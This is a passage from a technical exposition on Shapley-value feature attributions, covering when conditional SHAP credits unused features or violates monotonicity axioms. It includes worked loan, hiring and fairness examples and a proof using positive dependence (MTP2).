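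SHAP's consistency theorem does not apply to this pair in either direction, because x contributes more to the empty coalition in the first game (0.3 versus 0.05) but more to {y} in the second (0.02 versus 0).

The coefficient 0.1 is not special. For f₂ = cx the attribution of x is 0.35c, which is below 0.15 for every c under 3/7, or about 0.43. The limit depends on how often the features agree. If they agree with probability q and each is 1 half the time, x gets (q − 0.5)/2 under f₁ and c(1.5 − q)/2 under f₂, so the axiom fails for every positive c below

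(q − 0.5) / (1.5 − q).

This is zero for independent features (q = 0.5), 2/3 when they agree 90% of the time, and 1 when they always agree.

f₂ both adds a slope in x and drops the slope in y. The axiom permits this because its condition concerns only the slope in x. Someone comparing last year's model with this year's will usually find several changes too, since retraining rarely changes only one coefficient.

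### Published examples

Sundararajan and Najmi give a more lopsided example. A rare record, with probability ε, has x = 5 and y = 5. All other records have x = 1, and y is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The model is y², and the explained input is the rare record. Only that record has x = 5 or y = 5, so learning either value identifies it and raises the expected output from about 2.5 to 25. As ε approaches 0, each feature's attribution approaches 11.25, half of the 22.5 increase, even though the model does not use x.

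If y were the only column, it would get the whole 22.5. Adding a column that the model doesn't use therefore halves the credit of the column it does use. Sundararajan and Najmi also use this to argue that conditional attributions are not linear in the model. They treat y² as a model of y alone and x as a model of x alone, so y gets 22.5 and 0, which do not add up to the 13.25 it gets for y² + x. If all three models have both columns, however, y gets 11.25 for y², 2 for x and 13.25 for y² + x, so linearity holds. The example shows sensitivity to the list of features more than a failure of linearity.

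*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the clearest example. The model is f = x₁, and the second feature, which the model does not use, is an exact copy of the first, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The copy's attribution is x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when both features are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0, half of the total in each case. With nine unused copies, each of the ten features would get a tenth of the total.

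Merrick and Taly give an example in which crediting an unused feature hides a bias. A moving company's model recommends every man and no woman. Its inputs also include whether the applicant lifts well, but it does not use this feature. In the population, 10% are women who do not lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 50% are men who do. The average score is 0.9, and a man who lifts well scores 1. Since every good lifter in the population is a man, learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected score to 1, as does learning that he is a man. Both features therefore get 0.05, and the explanation presents lifting ability as equal in importance to sex, even though the model selects only on sex.

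The correlation need not be this extreme. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out a linear model with two features of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If the model is βx₂, the unused x₁ gets

φ₁ = (ρ/2)·β·x₁,

and x₂ gets the remainder, βx₂ − (ρ/2)βx₁. (The formula assumes that the expected value of each feature is linear in the other, as it is for normally distributed features.) With ρ = 0.5, β = 1, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the unused feature gets 0.75 and the used one 0.25.

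Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, use the same set-up with the model x₁, covariance σ and the input (0, 1). They give the attribution of x₂, which the model does not use, as −σ/2, but that is the value for x₁. The correct value for x₂ is +σ/2. The two attributions sum to zero because the prediction, 0, equals the average prediction. When σ is positive, x₁ therefore gets a negative attribution and the unused x₂ gets a positive one, even though there is no difference from the average to explain.

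Rozenfeld's formula also shows that the unused feature gets zero attribution at x₁ = 0, however high the correlation. Merrick and Taly therefore overstate the problem when they write that a feature correlated with the model's prediction gets nonzero attribution whether or not it affects the prediction. Dependence ensures only that an unused feature gets nonzero attribution for some model at some input.

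### A null player and an unused feature

None of these examples violates the game-theoretic version of Dummy, which applies only to null players, whose marginal contributions are all zero. In Janzing and colleagues' example, for the input (1, 1), the empty coalition, in which no feature is known, is worth 1/2, and the other three coalitions are worth 1. Adding the second feature to the empty coalition raises the worth from 1/2 to 1, so the second feature is not a null player, even though the model does not use it.

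Gevaert and Saeys call the two properties the *pointwise null* and *functional null* axioms. A method satisfies the pointwise axiom if it gives zero to the null players of every game it builds, and the functional axiom if it gives zero to unused features at every input. Conditional Shapley attributions satisfy the pointwise axiom, as any Shapley value does, but fail the functional one. Sundararajan and Najmi's version of Dummy is the functional axiom for single features.

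The pointwise and functional properties differ in the same way as game-level and model-level strong monotonicity, and a similar condition removes the difference. Gevaert and Saeys prove that a method with the pointwise property also has the functional one if its way of removing features breaks down a model that ignores x_i into parts that also ignore x_i. Replacing absent features with baseline values meets this condition, but taking a conditional expectation does not, because E[y | x] depends on x even though y does not.

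*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), a study of what it can mean to call a feature irrelevant, uses "pointwise" in a different sense. It defines a feature as pointwise null at an input if the model's slope in that feature is zero there, locally null if the model ignores the feature in a neighbourhood, and globally null if the model ignores it everywhere. Dummy concerns only globally null features. A feature with zero slope at the explained input can deserve credit, as in the earlier example of a curve at its peak.

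### Only independence rules it out

Gevaert and Saeys's condition is sufficient for Dummy. For conditional expectations, there is a necessary and sufficient condition, which limits what any repair can achieve. Suppose that each feature has finitely many values and that every combination of values has positive probability. Then conditional attributions satisfy Dummy for feature i, for all models and inputs, if and only if X_i is independent of the other features taken together.

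If X_i is independent of the other features, learning x_i never changes their conditional distribution, whichever of them are already known. If the model does not use X_i, the feature therefore adds nothing to any coalition and gets zero attribution. This holds even if the other features are correlated with each other.

For the converse, pick any combination z of values for the other features, and let the model output 1 when those features equal z and 0 otherwise. This model ignores x_i. Now explain an input that differs from z in every one of the other features. (A feature that has only one value plays no role, so we can leave it out.) As soon as one of the other features is in the coalition, the output is certain to be 0, with or without x_i. Feature i can therefore contribute only to the empty coalition, which has weight 1/n among n features:

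φ_i(f) = [ P(z | x_i) − P(z) ] / n.

The Dummy axiom requires this to be zero. Since z and x_i were arbitrary, learning x_i cannot change the probability of any combination of the other features, so feature i is independent of them.

In the example with 80% agreement, if z is y = 1, the model is f₁ = y. For the input (1, 0), the formula gives x an attribution of (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.15. This attribution is positive even though the model ignores x and the prediction, 0, is below the average of 0.5.

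Real tables nearly always contain impossible combinations, such as a ten-year-old with a driving licence, so the assumption that every combination occurs would be a serious restriction. A different choice of input removes it. Fix x_i, and let z be the combination of the other features whose probability rises by the largest factor when one learns x_i. Call that factor M, so that P(z | x_i) = M·P(z). Use the same model as before, but now explain the input in which the other features equal z. For any set S of the other features, the probability of the values z_S can rise by a factor of at most M, because no single combination rises by more. Hence

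P(z | z_S, x_i) = P(z | x_i) / P(z_S | x_i) ≥ M·P(z) / [M·P(z_S)] = P(z | z_S).

Every marginal contribution of feature i is therefore non-negative. Its contribution to the empty coalition is (M − 1)·P(z), which is positive unless M = 1. If M = 1 for every x_i, no combination becomes more likely, and since probabilities add to one, none becomes less likely either. So Dummy implies independence here too.

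The second proof relies on only two properties of the Shapley weights, that none is negative and that the empty coalition's weight is positive. Replacing the Shapley weights with those of the Banzhaf value, or any others with these properties, therefore still gives credit to unused features under the same conditions. A rule that counted only the last contribution, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), would avoid this, since an unused feature adds nothing once all the others are known. But when one feature is an exact copy of another, this rule gives both zero, and the attributions no longer add up to the prediction minus the average.

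Dummy holds for every feature only if each feature is independent of all the others together, which makes the features mutually independent. The conditional and random-baseline value functions are then the same, and so are their attributions. So if conditional attributions differ from random-baseline attributions, they give credit to an unused feature in at least one case.

Strong monotonicity implies Dummy, so it can hold for every feature, every pair of models and every input only if the features are independent. Even among independent features, the one-sided condition of the previous section rules out any feature with a value between two others. This leaves only independent features with at most two values each, such as separate coin tosses. On any other data with finitely many values, some pair of models violates the axiom at some input, although a given pair may not.

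### Use or information

Researchers have long disagreed about whether it is an error to credit a feature the model does not use. Gevaert and Saeys call this the indirect influence debate. Kumar and colleagues note that it concerns only dependent features.

Those who defend the credit object to the alternative, random baselines, which require the model's output for inputs that combine parts of the explained input with parts of a background record. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, point out that in census data this can produce a person who has never married and is also a husband. The model never saw such people in training, and its output for them may be meaningless. Conditional expectations average only over records that could occur. Rozenfeld counts Aas, Jullum and Løland, who developed methods for estimating conditional expectations when features are dependent,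 among the defenders.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, and averaged the attributions over the data. With spliced inputs, marital status got clearly more credit than relationship, the person's role in the household. With conditional expectations, the two features got equal credit because they are so tightly correlated. Frye and colleagues consider the second result correct because it accounts for the correlation. They also read the first as evidence that the network depends directly on marital status more than on relationship. If that is right, the equal credit hides this difference.

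Raskutti and colleagues give a deeper argument for conditional attributions. They consider two features that are always equal, and the models x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂. The two models give the same output on every record that can occur, yet the first ignores x₁ and the second uses it. Whether a model "uses" x₁ then depends on its behaviour for inputs that never arise. Conditional attributions are the same for both models because they depend only on outputs for possible records, while random-baseline attributions differ. To someone who cares only about what the model does in practice, that difference is an artefact of how somebody wrote the formula, but it matters to anyone who may deploy the model on a population where the two features are not always equal.

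The other side holds that an explanation should describe the model. Janzing and colleagues argue this in causal terms, distinguishing a person's real attribute from the number typed into the program. The attributes may influence each other in unknown ways, but the program's output depends only on the typed numbers. Setting the inputs in S to their explained values does not change the distribution of the other inputs, so the expected output is the random-baseline worth of S. An unused input gets zero because changing it does not affect the output. The argument requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. On this view, SHAP should not use the conditional expectation at all, and estimating it more accurately makes SHAP worse.

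Frye and colleagues reply that this treats only the path from inputs to output as causal. They want an explanation to include causal relations within the data too. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rozenfeld reports that *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) proposes choosing between the two approaches by purpose, using random baselines to explain the model and conditional expectations to explore relationships in the data.

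Rozenfeld rejects the compromise. He shows that for two features the conditional attribution is the average of two causal analyses, one in which x₁ causes x₂ and one in which x₂ causes x₁. He concludes that the method is unsound because it turns correlation into causation in both directions at once. The identity is correct, but it does not justify so strong a conclusion. The conditional attribution can also be read without any causal claim, as the average change in one's forecast of the output on learning x₁. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) takes this view, citing Jethani and colleagues, who describe conditional values as reflecting the information a feature communicates and not the model's algebraic dependence on it. The identity does rule out using the attribution to predict what would happen if someone changed x₁.

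### Proxies and fairness

The disagreement matters most when the unused feature is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine an analyst who requires that a feature play no role in a model, and the model does not use it. A conditional attribution may still give the feature considerable credit and lead the analyst to conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

A defender can answer that the analyst should be worried. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that deleting a protected attribute from the data does not ensure equal treatment, because other features can encode it. If a lender's model does not use race but relies on a postcode that reveals it, a nonzero attribution for race seems like a useful warning.

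How good an alarm it is can be calculated. When an unused attribute A accompanies a single other feature, its attribution is

½ · ( E[f(X) | A = a] − E[f(X)] ),

half the difference between the average score of the person's group and the overall average. This is zero for every group exactly when all groups have the same average score. That comes close to demographic parity, the fairness criterion under which scores are independent of the protected attribute.

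The relation weakens as features are added. If x is the protected attribute in the earlier example f₁ = y, and we add eight exact copies of y to the table, any one of the nine columns determines the output. x then contributes only when it comes first among the ten features, so its attribution falls from 0.15 to 0.3/10 = 0.03. The model has not changed, and neither has the disparity, since the group with x = 1 still averages 0.8 against 0.5 overall. An auditor who relied on the attribution would think that the disparity had fallen by four-fifths. The difference in group averages is easier to compute than any Shapley value and does not change when columns are copied.

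The census experiment supports the same conclusion. Sex got a relatively small share of the credit under ordinary conditional attributions. It got the largest share of any feature only when Frye and colleagues restricted the average to orders in which age, sex, native country and race came before features they can influence, such as occupation and hours worked. Sex was then credited with about 3 percentage points of the network's 85% accuracy. The conditional expectation captured this indirect effect, but averaging over all orders had mostly hidden it.

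The opposite error is also possible. In the mover example, the model uses only sex, the protected attribute, but lifting gets half the credit. A rejected woman's lawyer would want to know that the model selects on sex alone, but the conditional attributions for the man who was hired suggest that it weighs sex and lifting equally.

Raskutti and colleagues trace such conflicts to how irrelevance is defined. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the attribute, individual fairness requires the model not to respond to it locally, and counterfactual fairness requires the prediction to stay the same when one intervenes on it. A model can meet one criterion and fail another, so no single attribution can show that it meets all three. Ferrara describes a test for proxies that gives no credit to unused features. An auditor computes Shapley attributions for many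 people and trains a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict each person's group from the attributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first treats the groups differently, even if their average scores are equal.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is fair for Dummy, since someone who wants explanations to reflect information can knowingly give it up. But giving up Dummy also means giving up strong monotonicity.

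## Two correlated Gaussian features: when a larger coefficient lowers the attribution

A feature that the model uses can also lose credit when its coefficient increases. Sundararajan and Najmi motivated strong monotonicity with two linear models that differ in one coefficient. When the features are correlated, the attributions for such a pair may violate strong monotonicity. For two normally distributed features, the attributions are simple enough to show exactly when this happens.

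### The formula

Let f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where the features are jointly normal (Gaussian) with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Measuring each feature in standard deviations from its average brings any other normal pair to this form. The expected value of each feature is then linear in the other, E[X₂ | X₁ = x₁] = ρx₁ and E[X₁ | X₂ = x₂] = ρx₂, so the four coalition values are

v(∅) = 0

v({1}) = β₁x₁ + β₂ρx₁

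v({2}) = β₂x₂ + β₁ρx₂

v(N) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂.

Feature 1 adds (β₁ + β₂ρ)x₁ if it comes first and β₁(x₁ − ρx₂) if it comes second. The average is

φ₁ = β₁(x₁ − ρx₂/2) + β₂ρx₁/2.

Rozenfeld writes this as β₁x₁ plus a correction, (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂), which he finds difficult to interpret. The two halves of the correction have separate explanations:

- β₁x₁ is the feature's own effect, and its whole attribution when ρ = 0.
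- −β₁ρx₂/2 is a deduction for what x₂ already revealed. When x₂ comes first, it creates an expectation of ρx₂ for x₁ and collects the credit for it. Feature 1 then gets credit only for the difference between its value and that expectation. This happens in half of the orders.
- β₂ρx₁/2 is credit for what x₁ reveals about x₂ in the other half of the orders. It is all that remains when β₁ = 0, and is then the credit for an unused feature.

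The correction has the opposite sign in φ₂, so correlation moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total.

### A positive attribution that falls

Suppose a loan model scores applicants on income (x₁) and savings (x₂), which have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant's income is 0.5 standard deviations above average, and her savings are 1.5 standard deviations above average. The bank raises the coefficient of income from 1 to 2 and keeps the coefficient of savings at 1.

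| β₁ | v({income}) | v({savings}) | v(N) | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Her score rises by 0.5, entirely because the coefficient of income is larger. Yet the attribution of income falls from 0.1 to 0, and the attribution of savings rises by 0.6 although its coefficient has not changed.

Given savings of 1.5, the expected income is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The actual income of 0.5 is above average but below this expectation, so learning it after savings lowers the forecast of the score. Doubling the income coefficient doubles this drop from 0.7 to 1.4. When income is learned first, its contribution rises by only 0.5, from 0.9 to 1.4. Because one marginal contribution rises and the other falls, SHAP's consistency theorem does not apply to this pair of models.

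### A negative attribution that shrinks

Now suppose a hiring model rewards years of experience (x₁) and recent training (x₂), which have a correlation of −0.8. The coefficient of training is 2. A candidate has experience one standard deviation above average and average training, so x = (1, 0). The employer raises the coefficient of experience from 0.2 to 0.6.

With the smaller coefficient, experience gets an attribution of −0.6 because long experience suggests that a candidate's training is out of date, and the model gives training ten times as much weight as experience. With the larger coefficient, experience gets −0.2. The signed attribution rises, but its magnitude falls by two-thirds, which violates strong monotonicity.

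The consistency theorem applies here because both marginal contributions of experience rise by 0.4, from −1.4 to −1.0 and from 0.2 to 0.6. The feature's attribution also rises by 0.4. This change therefore satisfies SHAP's consistency but violates model-level strong monotonicity.

### The sign condition

With β₂ fixed, the attribution is a straight line in β₁:

φ₁ = aβ₁ + b, where a = x₁ − ρx₂/2 and b = β₂ρx₁/2.

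Strong monotonicity requires |aβ₁ + b| never to fall as β₁ increases from zero. The derivative of its square is 2a²β₁ + 2ab, which is non-negative for every β₁ ≥ 0 exactly when

ab ≥ 0.

In other words, a and b must not have opposite signs. They do in both examples, with a = −0.1 and b = 0.2 in the loan example and a = 1 and b = −0.8 in the hiring example.

When the signs are opposite, the attribution's magnitude is |a| times the distance between β₁ and r = |b/a|, the coefficient at which the attribution is zero. Increasing β₁ therefore violates the axiom exactly when the average of the old and new coefficients is below r. In the loan example r = 2, so raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 is a violation, but raising it from 1 to 4 is not, because the attribution goes from 0.1 to −0.2 and so grows in magnitude.

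### Signed or absolute?

An alternative is to require that the signed attribution never fall when the model gets steeper. Lundberg and Lee's consistency and Sarpong and Commey's version of it are also signed, but they concern marginal contributions. For the linear model, the signed requirement holds when a ≥ 0, whatever b is. The following examples cover the four combinations of signs.

| Example | a | b | Signed version | Magnitude version |
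|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = (1, 1), ρ = 0.8, β₂ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | holds | holds |
| Loan: x = (0.5, 1.5), ρ = 0.8, β₂ = 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | fails | fails |
| Hiring: x = (1, 0), ρ = −0.8, β₂ = 2 | 1 | −0.8 | holds | fails |
| x = (−1, −1), ρ = 0.8, β₂ = 1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | fails | holds |

The hiring example is a weaker objection to conditional attributions than the loan example. The hiring model rewards experience more than before, so it seems right that experience now counts less heavily against the candidate. The attribution misleads only users who rank features by magnitude, though many do. The loan example violates strong monotonicity whether we compare signed attributions or their magnitudes.

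Adopting the signed version throughout would not help, because it fails even for independent features, as in the earlier example of a below-average income.

### Which inputs are at risk

Take β₂ > 0; for β₂ < 0, the cases of positive and negative correlation swap. If ρ is positive, a and b have opposite signs only when x₁ lies strictly between 0 and ρx₂/2. That means x₁ is on the same side of its average as x₂ would lead one to expect, but less than half as far out. The share of the population in this region is

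[arctan(t) − arctan(t/2)] / π, with t = ρ/√(1 − ρ²).

This is about 8% for a correlation of 0.5 and 11% for 0.8, which is close to the maximum for any correlation.

If ρ is negative, the region is reversed, and only inputs with x₁ between 0 and ρx₂/2 are safe. With a correlation of −0.8, about 89% of inputs are at risk, but often only when the coefficient is small. When x₂ is at its mean, r is |β₂ρ|/2, so in the hiring example an increase violates the axiom only if the old and new coefficients average less than 0.8.

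β₂ and ρ commonly have opposite signs. This happens whenever a model uses one feature to subtract noise from another. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) studies a measurement x₁ = z + η, where z is the signal to be predicted and η is noise, and a second feature x₂ = η. On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting z, but x₁ − x₂ equals z. A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor.

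In their data, z is −1 or 1. If z and η are instead independent standard normal variables, and the model is cx₁ − x₂, the attribution of x₁ is

φ₁ = c(x₁ − x₂/2) − x₁/4.

When x₂ = 0, the attribution is (c − 1/4)x₁, so raising c from 0.1 to 0.2 shrinks its magnitude from 0.15|x₁| to 0.05|x₁|. But the ideal coefficient is 1, and for small changes around 1 the axiom fails only when x₁ is between x₂/2 and 2x₂/3. Two well-trained models would therefore rarely violate the axiom, although it can formally fail for most inputs.

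### When the other coefficient changes too

The sign condition holds β₂ fixed, but strong monotonicity lets the steeper model have any β₂.

At x = (1, 1) with ρ = 0.8, the attribution of x₁ is φ₁ = 0.6β₁ + 0.4β₂. With β₂ fixed at 1, increasing β₁ raises φ₁, so it cannot violate the axiom. But if β₁ rises from 1 to 1.5 while β₂ drops from 1 to 0, φ₁ falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The larger β₁ adds 0.3, but the drop in β₂ removes the 0.4 that x₁ received through its correlation with x₂.

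Such a pair exists whenever ρx₁ is not zero. If β₂ is chosen so that b has the same sign as aβ₁, removing x₂ from the model reduces the attribution's magnitude from |aβ₁| + |b| to |aβ₁|, and a small enough increase in β₁ does not offset the reduction. If ρx₁ is zero, b is zero for every β₂, and no pair of linear models violates the axiom. With correlated features, strong monotonicity therefore holds among linear models only when x₁ is exactly average, which has probability zero for a normally distributed feature.

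Sundararajan and Najmi note that, without regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients), the coefficients of two highly correlated features can vary significantly without much change in the predictions on the data. At ρ = 1 the features are equal, and each gets (β₁ + β₂)x₁/2. Raising β₁ and lowering β₂ by the same amount then changes neither attribution. If β₁ rises by 1 while β₂ falls by 2, both attributions fall by x₁/2 when x₁ is positive.

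Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, defend the equal split for a related measure of importance. In their example, f = 10⁶x₁ + x₂ and x₁ is always 10⁶ times x₂. The first feature has by far the larger coefficient and variance, yet both receive equal importance. They consider this reasonable because either feature alone determines the output. This judges a feature's importance by how much it reveals about the output, not by how much f uses it.

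### More than two features

For a linear model, averaging the output over the absent features is the same as setting them to their average values. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use this to write v(S) as the model's output with every absent feature at its conditional mean, E[X_j | X_S = x_S]. Normality is not needed for this step. With two features of mean zero and any joint distribution,

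φ₁ = β₁(x₁ − E[X₁ | x₂]/2) + β₂E[X₂ | x₁]/2,

and the sign condition applies with these conditional means in place of ρx₂ and ρx₁. In Wilming and colleagues' two-class data, for example, E[X₂ | x₁] is a curve and not a straight line, because the data are a mixture of two normal distributions.

What normality adds is an explicit formula for the conditional means. If μ is the vector of means and Σ the covariance matrix,

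E[X | X_S = x_S] = μ + Σ_{:,S} Σ_{S,S}⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S),

where Σ_{:,S} contains the columns of Σ for the features in S, and Σ_{S,S} contains only their rows as well. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, insert this into the Shapley formula. For a model with one output and coefficient vector β, their result is

φ_i = βᵀ M_i (x − μ).

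The matrix M_i is a weighted average, over all coalitions, of the change in the conditional-mean matrix when feature i joins. With two standardised features, M₁ has first row (1, −ρ/2) and second row (ρ/2, 0), which gives the formula for φ₁ above.

The sign condition still applies because φ_i is still linear in the coefficients. Let a be entry i of the vector M_i(x − μ), and let b be the sum of its other entries, each multiplied by its feature's coefficient. With the other coefficients fixed, strong monotonicity holds for feature i at x exactly when ab ≥ 0. If those coefficients may change, all the other entries must be zero. M_i depends only on the covariances, so an auditor can compute it once and use it to check any input or pair of coefficients. However, the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature.

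With three features, a feature the model doesn't use can get a nonzero attribution even when its value is exactly average. Suppose every pair has correlation 0.5, the model is f = x₂, and the input has x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 3. Given x₃, the expected value of x₁ is 1.5. Learning that x₁ is 0 lowers the forecast of x₂ from 1.5 to 1. This change has a Shapley weight of 1/6, so x₁ gets −0.5 × 1/6 = −1/12. With only two features, learning that x₁ is average would not change the forecast of x₂.

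Several other papers derive closed forms, mostly to save computation:

- Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, derive an efficient method for computing the conditional attributions of linear models.
- *WeightedSHAP* (2022) gives a formula for each marginal contribution when the features form clusters, with equal correlations within a cluster and none between clusters.
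- *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) gives an expression equivalent to that of Biccari and colleagues, as an average over all orders of the features. It applies the expression to a linear approximation of a nonlinear model, with the model's gradient at the explained input as the coefficients.

All of these require the conditional means. Aas, Jullum and Løland warn that estimating them properly is not straightforward in general. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) found in simulations that methods assuming a particular distribution gave the most accurate attributions when that assumption was nearly correct. For most real data the distribution is unknown, and an error in the estimated correlation could change the sign of a or b.

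### Importance over the whole population

Owen and Prieur also give closed forms for the global importance of a feature in a linear Gaussian model. They take the worth of a coalition to be the variance of E[f(X) | X_S], the part of the output's variance that its features explain. For two standardised features, the importance of feature 1 works out as

β₁²(1 − ρ²/2) + β₁β₂ρ + β₂²ρ²/2.

This importance is never negative, so its signed and absolute values are the same. If β₂ρ ≥ 0, it increases with β₁ for every β₁ ≥ 0. The violation in the loan example therefore disappears at the population level, where the importance of income rises from 1.8 to 4.64.

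If β₂ρ is negative, importance falls as β₁ grows from zero to |β₂ρ|/(2 − ρ²), then rises. In the hiring example, the importance of experience is 1.28 when its coefficient is zero, 0.99 when it is 0.2, and 0.56 when it is 0.6. The paper *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also reports an importance of 1.28 for an unused feature in a simulation with an exact solution. When β₂ρ is negative, making a model depend more on a feature can therefore lower both the feature's attribution for one person and its importance for the population.

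## Raising a feature's value: demand monotonicity and positive dependence

Unlike the loan and hiring examples, which changed the model for a fixed input, demand monotonicity concerns changes to the input of a fixed model. It requires that if a model never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value never lowers its attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional attributions can also violate this rule. Their example uses the model f = 100x + y and three equally likely data records, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

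For example, suppose an employer awards 100 points for a degree (x) and 1 point for a certificate (y), and every candidate has at least one of the two. Compare a candidate who has only a degree with one who has both.

| Explained candidate | v(∅) | v({degree}) | v({certificate}) | v(N) | Degree | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree only, (1, 0) | 67.33 | 100.5 | 100 | 100 | 16.58 | 16.08 |
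| Both, (1, 1) | 67.33 | 100.5 | 51 | 101 | 41.58 | −7.92 |

The certificate raises the score from 100 to 101, but its attribution falls from 16.08 to −7.92. Lacking the certificate therefore gets a positive attribution, and having it gets a negative one.

This happens because anyone without a certificate must have a degree, so learning that y = 0 raises the expected score from 67.33 to 100. Only half of the candidates with a certificate have a degree, so learning that y = 1 lowers the expected score to 51. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that readers of these attributions may conclude that the model is not monotone. A candidate might even decide that the certificate would hurt her.

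### What changes when a feature's value rises

Let t be the value of feature i in the explained input, and keep the other values fixed. The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S, X_i = t] − E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The second term does not involve t. If we raise t to t′ and subtract the old attribution from the new one, the worths of all coalitions without feature i therefore cancel:

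φ_i(t′) − φ_i(t) = Σ over S of weight(S) · { E[f(X) | X_S = x_S, X_i = t′] − E[f(X) | X_S = x_S, X_i = t] }

The weights are positive, so the attribution can fall only if at least one of these conditional expectations falls.

The example has two coalitions without the certificate, each with weight 1/2. The certificate raises the expected score from 100 to 101 when the degree is known, but lowers it from 100 to 51 when nothing else is known. The attribution therefore changes by (1 − 49)/2 = −24.

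The −49 combines 1 point for the certificate itself with a loss of 50 points, because the probability of a degree drops from 1 to 1/2. For any model βx + y with two yes-or-no features, the same split gives a change of

1 + βd/2, where d = P(x = 1 | y = 1) − P(x = 1 | y = 0).

In Sundararajan and Najmi's data, d is −1/2, so the attribution falls for every β above 4. A coefficient of 100 just makes the failure larger. If d were −0.01, β would have to exceed 200 for the attribution to fall.

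The formula of the previous section gives a similar result for two normally distributed features and a linear model. Raising x₁ by one unit changes its attribution by β₁ + β₂ρ/2. In the loan example both terms are positive, so demand monotonicity holds even though strong monotonicity fails. In the hiring example, with a coefficient of 0.2 for experience, the change is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so experience gets less credit when a candidate has more of it.

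The failure occurs even though the model, 100x + y, has no interactions. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) states that when a feature enters a model additively, a plot of its SHAP values against its own values has the same shape as its effect in the model, so a monotone effect is visible in the plot. This is true with random baselines, where the certificate would get y − 2/3, which rises by 1 point. It cannot be true in general with conditional expectations, because the certificate's attribution here falls by 24 points.

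### When the feature is independent of the others

Suppose that X_i is independent of the other features taken together. Learning its value then does not change the distribution of the rest, and each difference in the formula is an average of

f(x_S, t′, X_rest) − f(x_S, t, X_rest),

which is never negative if the model never decreases in feature i. Demand monotonicity therefore holds for that feature, as averaging over baselines already showed for fully independent data. The cancellation formula adds that the other features may depend on each other in any way, and that the model may rise or fall in them.

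If every combination of values can occur and the model may depend on the other features in any way, independence is also necessary for demand monotonicity, as it is for Dummy, and by the same argument. Let f again output 1 for one combination z of the other features and 0 otherwise. Neither f nor −f ever decreases in feature i, so if demand monotonicity holds for both, the attribution of feature i cannot change with its value t. For an input that differs from z in every other feature, that attribution is [P(z | X_i = t) − P(z)]/n. P(z | X_i = t) must therefore be the same for every t, so X_i is independent of the other features.

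The proof requires replacing f with −f. We can't do this if we consider only models that never decrease in any feature, and some kinds of dependence then become harmless.

### Positive dependence

In the hiring pool, a higher y made a lower x more likely, and the model rewarded x. If higher values of one feature make higher values of the others more likely, both parts of the change should point the same way. The condition that makes this precise is MTP2, short for multivariate total positivity of order 2:

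p(x∨y) · p(x∧y) ≥ p(x) · p(y) for all x and y.

Here p is the probability or density of a whole record, and x and y are two records. The record x∨y takes the larger of the two values in each feature, and x∧y takes the smaller. Karlin and Rinott (1980) studied such distributions, which include all those with independent features, in *Classes of orderings of measures and related correlation inequalities*. Economists call the property affiliation, a term from Milgrom and Weber (1982), who used it in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* to describe bidders whose estimates of an object's value tend to be high together.

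The theorem needed here is one of the results on which Milgrom and Weber built their analysis of auctions. If Z₁, …, Z_k are affiliated and H never decreases in any of them, then the conditional expectation of H given the values of some of the variables never decreases in those values. With the features as the variables and the model as H, every difference in the cancellation formula is at least zero. Hence:

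*If the features are MTP2 and the model never decreases in any feature, conditional attributions satisfy demand monotonicity for every feature.*

One can see why the theorem holds by fixing the known values x_S and comparing two values t < t′ of feature i. Let r be the values of the remaining features, and let

L(r) = p(r | x_S, t′) / p(r | x_S, t)

be the factor by which the combination r becomes more likely when t rises to t′. (For simplicity, suppose both probabilities are positive.) Take r′ at least as large as r in every feature, and apply the MTP2 inequality to the records (x_S, t, r′) and (x_S, t′, r). The result is L(r′) ≥ L(r), so raising t moves probability towards higher values of the other features. For any function h of those features,

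E[h | x_S, t′] = E[h·L | x_S, t] = E[h | x_S, t] + cov(h, L | x_S, t).

*Total Positivity in Markov Structures* (Fallat, Lauritzen and colleagues, 2015) explains that two non-decreasing functions of MTP2 variables never have a negative covariance, and that conditioning preserves the MTP2 property. If h is non-decreasing, the covariance is therefore at least zero, and the expectation does not fall. The direct effect of t on the model only adds to the expectation.

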